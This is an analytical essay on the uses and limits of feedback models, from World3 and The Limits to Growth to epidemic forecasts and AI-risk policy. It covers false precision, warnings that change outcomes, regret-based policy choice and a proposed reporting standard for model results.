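In *The Limits to Growth*, Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens used World3 to find the world's likely "behavior mode" as it neared physical limits. Population might level off smoothly, overshoot and swing back, or overshoot and do lasting damage to what supports it. They compared this to predicting the path of a ball thrown in the air. Anyone can predict that it will rise, slow down and fall, but predicting where and when it will land takes detailed measurements. They left the vertical scales off their graphs, made the dates vague, and wrote that none of the runs was a prediction. They also wrote that each run was valid only until growth ended, because a collapse would change people's behavior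 in ways the team had not modeled.

*The Limits to Growth* concludes that if present trends continue, growth will reach its limits within a hundred years, and "the most probable result" is a sudden and uncontrollable decline. It therefore names the most probable outcome for a period in which, by its own account, the model is no longer valid. It also states that without a major change in the present system, growth "will certainly stop" within a century. Both statements are conditional, but the condition is that the world carries on as it is, which many readers would take to be the expected future.

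Creative Computing's *Doomsday, Says MIT Computer, May Be Just 100 Years Away* (1976) reprints the New York Times story about the book. In it, Dennis Meadows drops the condition and says, "We are certainly going to stop growing." When critics objected that many of the equations rested on opinion, he answered that the numbers were good because the model fitted the trends from 1900 to 1970. This defense is odd because the model's numbers were supposed to matter much less than its general pattern.

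Other accounts claimed more than the model showed. About two years after the book came out, Time magazine reported that it predicted mass suffocation or starvation soon after 2000 unless growth stopped, but in the standard run, population doesn't start to fall until 2030. Open Culture's headline, *M.I.T. Computer Program Predicts in 1973 That Civilization Will End by 2040* (2026), leaves out any condition.

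The researchers who wrote the book later said in Grist that such headlines had astonished them. They had meant to give both a warning and a vision, and had seen many possible futures, "some terrible, some terrific." They complained that the press reported the danger and the urgency but left out their second conclusion, that people could still change course. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't explain why they themselves used the words "most probable" and "certainly."

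Two later assessments focus on how the modelers wanted people to use the results. Allen (1975), in the RAND paper *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, examined what Forrester and Meadows thought made a model valid and useful. Allen concluded that they generally overstated how suitable their model was as a policy tool, and that models of this kind needed much more scientific work before policymakers could rely on them.

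Hayes (2012), in *Computation and the Human Predicament*, came to a similar view after translating World3 into JavaScript line by line. He agrees that exponential growth can't last, but calls the model "more a polemical tool than a scientific instrument." He contrasts World3, which about a dozen people put together in a year or two, with climate models, which several hundred researchers in competing groups have built on decades of measurements and well-understood physics.

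Hayes is slightly unfair when he complains of "blunt statements about the future," because the statement he quotes begins with "if." His stronger evidence is that Forrester, testifying to a congressional committee in the 1970s, recommended curtailing investment in industrialization and food production to slow population growth. Nobody should give that advice based on a modeled pattern without good reason to think the world follows it. Calling the result a "behavior mode" makes the claim less precise, but the claim still needs just as much evidence.

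The pattern also depended on the modelers' choices. They wrote that it generally survived even rather large changes in the data, but three changes of 10 percent later proved enough to avert the collapse. They also reported that the pattern survived every technological improvement they tested. Passell, Roberts and Ross (1972), in *The Limits to Growth*, a review for the New York Times, note that each improvement had a ceiling. For example, technology could double crop yields and cut pollution per unit of output by three quarters, but no more, while demand grew exponentially, so collapse followed sooner or later. The reviewers overstated their case when they wrote that every simulation ended in collapse, since the book they reviewed includes runs in which people deliberately limit growth and the world stays fairly stable.

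### Precise numbers for poorly understood quantities

The World3 team needed a curve for how pollution shortens people's lives, but the only statistical studies were about air pollution. The team reasoned that some effect must exist, so leaving it out would be a worse mistake than guessing. They tried several curves, and the general pattern of the model's results hardly changed. They then chose a curve in which ten times as much pollution has almost no effect on life expectancy and a hundred times as much has a large one.

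This is a sensible way to build a model, but the output can mislead people who didn't build it, because a guessed curve and a measured one produce equally smooth graphs. Critics of system dynamics have long objected that exact numbers make poorly understood things look settled. The five-year example from earlier gave a risk of 14.4 percent with no response. The arithmetic is correct, but if the true hazard could be three times higher or lower than the invented one, the risk is anywhere from 5 to 37 percent, and the ".4" adds no information about the danger.

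By contrast, the AI Safety Camp team that modeled pausing AI reports that building the model made them aware of more and more things they did not know. They became uncomfortable with assumptions they had never examined once they had to make them precise enough to calculate with. It is easy to agree, for instance, that public anger leads to regulation, but modeling this requires numbers for how much anger leads to how much regulation and how long it takes, which nobody has measured.

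The critics are describing people who use models, while the modelers are describing people who build them. Someone who has to choose a number for a model learns that the evidence for it is missing, but someone who sees only the final graph does not. Brewer (1975), in *An Analyst's View of the Uses and Abuses of Modeling for Decisionmaking*, complained that the people who used models did not know where the information in them came from, and that the experts who did know had given up responsibility for it. The modelers' defense therefore holds only if they publish their list of unknowns with the results.

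It also fails for choices that the modelers don't notice they are making. In World3, health services, food, pollution and crowding all affect life expectancy, and Hayes points out that the team had to decide whether to add or multiply these effects. If health services fell to zero, multiplying would reduce life expectancy to zero, while adding would still let the other three factors determine it. World3 multiplies the effects, then limits the result to between 20 and 80 years. A list of the model's more than 400 uncertain numbers could easily leave out that decision.

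*The Limits to Growth* gives another argument for publishing a rough model. It says that decisions can't wait for a perfect model, so people will make them using some model, "mental or written, in any case." The same argument came up over *AI 2027*, when titotal objected that people were basing serious life decisions on a poor model. Someone who ignores that model and carries on as before is also relying on a forecast, namely that AI won't change much soon.

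A written model is better than a guess based on the same information, because critics can find its mistakes. It is not better than an unstated judgment that accounts for something the model leaves out. For example, the world models had no prices, but a mining executive in 1972 would have expected scarce metals to become more expensive and customers to use less of them, even without a model.

How much evidence a policy needs also depends on the consequences of being wrong. A rough model of AI risk is enough to justify auditing the labs' safety tests for a year, because a government can easily stop the audits if they prove useless. Cutting investment in food production, as Forrester recommended, needs far better evidence.

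Modelers can also avoid some false precision by reporting a comparison or a pattern instead of a number. Lane writes in *What is a 'Policy Insight'?* that "the results of a quantitative system dynamics study are qualitative insights," though he admits that after so much mathematics the insight can feel like a T-shirt slogan. In the five-year example, the insight would be that a late rule does more harm when labs are racing. That is more likely to hold in the real world than any of the percentages it is based on.

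### Warnings that people heed

A weather forecast doesn't change the weather, but a forecast of an epidemic can change how the epidemic develops. Record and Pershing (2020), in *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics*, studied this with a simple model in which people respond to the forecast itself. The forecast is the largest share of the population that will be infected at one time:

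$$I = 1 - \frac{\beta}{\alpha} - \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\,\ln\frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the rate of contact between people, and $\beta$ is the rate at which infected people recover or die, which Record and Pershing set at 0.1. If nobody takes precautions, $\alpha$ is 1 and the peak is 67 percent. But the worse the forecast, the more people reduce their contacts, until

$$\alpha = 1 - 0.8\,I^2.$$

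If the forecaster publishes 67 percent, people cut their contacts to 0.64, and the correct forecast becomes 55 percent. If the forecaster then publishes 55 percent, people relax, and the correct forecast rises to 60 percent. Repeating this leads to 59 percent, the only forecast that stays correct after people respond to it.

When people responded to a forecast of infections, the peak fell by 12 percent, which matches Record and Pershing's simulations. When they responded to the current number of infections instead, it fell by only about 8 percent. A forecast also gave slow responders more time. If people took about 10 time units to change their behavior, responding to current infections lowered the peak by almost nothing, while responding to the forecast achieved most of the possible reduction.

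Forecasts that were too high lowered the peak even further, and forecasts that were too low raised it. Record and Pershing conclude that accuracy is only one part of a forecast's performance. They acknowledge that this raises the hard ethical question of whether to publish an accurate forecast when a more alarming one would do more good. The question gets harder if people's trust depends on a series of forecasts.

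There is less reason to exaggerate in forecasts of AI risk. The result depends on the assumption that a worse forecast always makes people more careful, but a forecast that powerful AI is near could also make a lab or a government hurry. Exaggeration can also discourage modest precautions. Passell and colleagues feared that if people believed pollution control was pointless without an end to growth, a power company could keep polluting and blame mankind. Similarly, someone who hears that only a worldwide halt can prevent an AI catastrophe may see no point in better safety tests.

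A warning that people heed will look like a bad forecast. Suppose a forecaster announces a 60 percent chance of an AI disaster within five years, the labs slow down in response, and no disaster happens. The forecaster's Brier score is $0.6^2 = 0.36$. Someone who said 10 percent gets a much better score of 0.01, even if the warning prevented the disaster.

Imperial College London published projections that millions would die of COVID-19 without social distancing. The US and British governments then took significant action, and the epidemic did not follow the worst case. We can't tell from the actual number of deaths whether the projections were right, because they assumed no distancing.

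Anyone whose prediction of disaster fails can claim that people listened. To prevent this, the forecaster can publish the parts of the forecast separately, for example a 60 percent chance of disaster if the labs carry on, a 10 percent chance if they cut their research computing power by half, and a 50 percent chance that they make the cut. If they make the cut and there is no disaster, the 10 percent scores 0.01 and the 50 percent scores 0.25. Finding out whether the warning caused the cut would still require looking at how the labs made their decision. No scoring rule can score the 60 percent, the most disputed of the three numbers, because the labs did not carry on as before.

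### Choosing policies without settling on a forecast

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND report, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) place *The Limits to Growth* in the "checkered history of predicting the future," which they say has discouraged policymakers from looking more than a few years ahead. They propose that analysts instead look for near-term actions that would work acceptably across a vast range of plausible futures. Analysts test each candidate policy under many combinations of assumptions, look for combinations in which the leading policy fails, and revise it to cope with them. In AI policy, for example, making developers liable for damage would fail in any future where no court survives to enforce it.

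The revised policy is often adaptive, meaning it changes with events. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) gives the example of a climate policy with a safety valve, which ensures emissions fall but keeps the cost from rising too high.

One way to compare policies without assigning a probability to each future is by regret, the difference between a policy's result in some future and the best result that any of the policies gives there. Here are some invented chances of catastrophe for three AI policies:

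| Policy | Safety research works | Safety research achieves little | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 40% | 40% | 32 points |
| Permanent speed limit on AI development | 8% | 50% | 10 points |
| Speed limit that ends after a year if audits find little progress on safety | 10% | 43% | 3 points |

The permanent limit does harm if safety research achieves little, because it prolongs the dangerous period. The limit with a review is always close to the best policy, though never the best.

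Gan's 2026 exercise about dividing computing power applies this idea to AI on a small scale, and its 5.9-point figure is a maximum regret. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a LessWrong post, proposes a much larger shared software model that would generate thousands of scenarios for organizations working on AI governance. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) have a similar aim in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They argue that the United States should prioritize avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, and keeping its options open, instead of trying to win the race or slow it. Running this strategy through thousands of simulated futures would test its robustness much more severely than argument alone.

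A serious weakness of the method is that its result depends on which futures the analyst includes. Suppose safety research works, but the labs hide their progress from the auditors to get rid of the speed limit. The limit with a review then leaves a 30 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 8 percent under the permanent limit. Its largest regret rises to 22 points, so the permanent limit now looks best. But if the chance of this future is only 1 percent, and the two original futures are about equally likely, the limit with a review still gives the lower average risk, 27 percent against 29. Looking only at the largest regret gives a far-fetched future as much weight as a likely one, and an analyst who leaves out the far-fetched one as implausible is still making a judgment about probability.

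Simulating many futures doesn't help either if they all come from the same faulty equations, as the million runs of World3 did. *Understanding World Models* notes that the Bariloche group's model, from about 1975, did not produce World3's difficulties with materials or food. A policy that did well in both models would have a better claim to be robust than one that did well in any number of World3 runs.

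### A reporting standard

Readers need six pieces of information to judge a result from a feedback model. The right-hand column gives them for one of Gan's results, in which all the racing labs follow the same rule for how much computing power to put into capability research.

| What to report | Gan's common rule |
|---|---|
| **Purpose.** What the model is for | Comparing rules for racing labs, not estimating the risk |
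| **Boundary.** What the model covers, and what it takes as given | Three labs, during the takeoff period only; computing power grows at a fixed rate |
| **Source of each number.** Whether it is a measurement, a fit or a guess | The 75 percent risk at full speed comes from an illustrative example; the yield of safety research is a fit to another judgment in that example |
| **Omitted responses.** Who might react in ways the model leaves out | Labs that break the rule or buy more chips; governments that act after an accident |
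| **Range.** How far the result moves under other plausible assumptions | A 6 percent risk if the labs can take 69 months; 47 percent if they can be at most 12 months late |
| **What would count against it.** Evidence that should change the conclusion | Audits showing that labs with more time learn little about safety, or that safety methods fail on the next generation of models |

The last row should name something that people could observe before a catastrophe, and the modeler should fill it in before seeing the data.

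Suppose a newspaper summarizes this work as follows:

> An economist's model shows that a shared speed limit would cut the risk of AI catastrophe from 75 to 6 percent.

Both numbers are in Gan's work, but a reader would take the 75 percent for a finding and the 6 percent for a promise. The model supports this instead:

Suppose three AI labs are racing, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and safety research works as well as Gan assumes. A speed limit that all three obey would lower that chance to 6 percent if they can take almost six years, but only to 47 percent if they can be at most a year late. If safety research instead achieves little, slowing down could make a catastrophe more likely.

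A one-sentence summary should omit the numbers but keep the condition, as in "A shared speed limit lowers the risk if the labs use the extra time to learn enough about safety."
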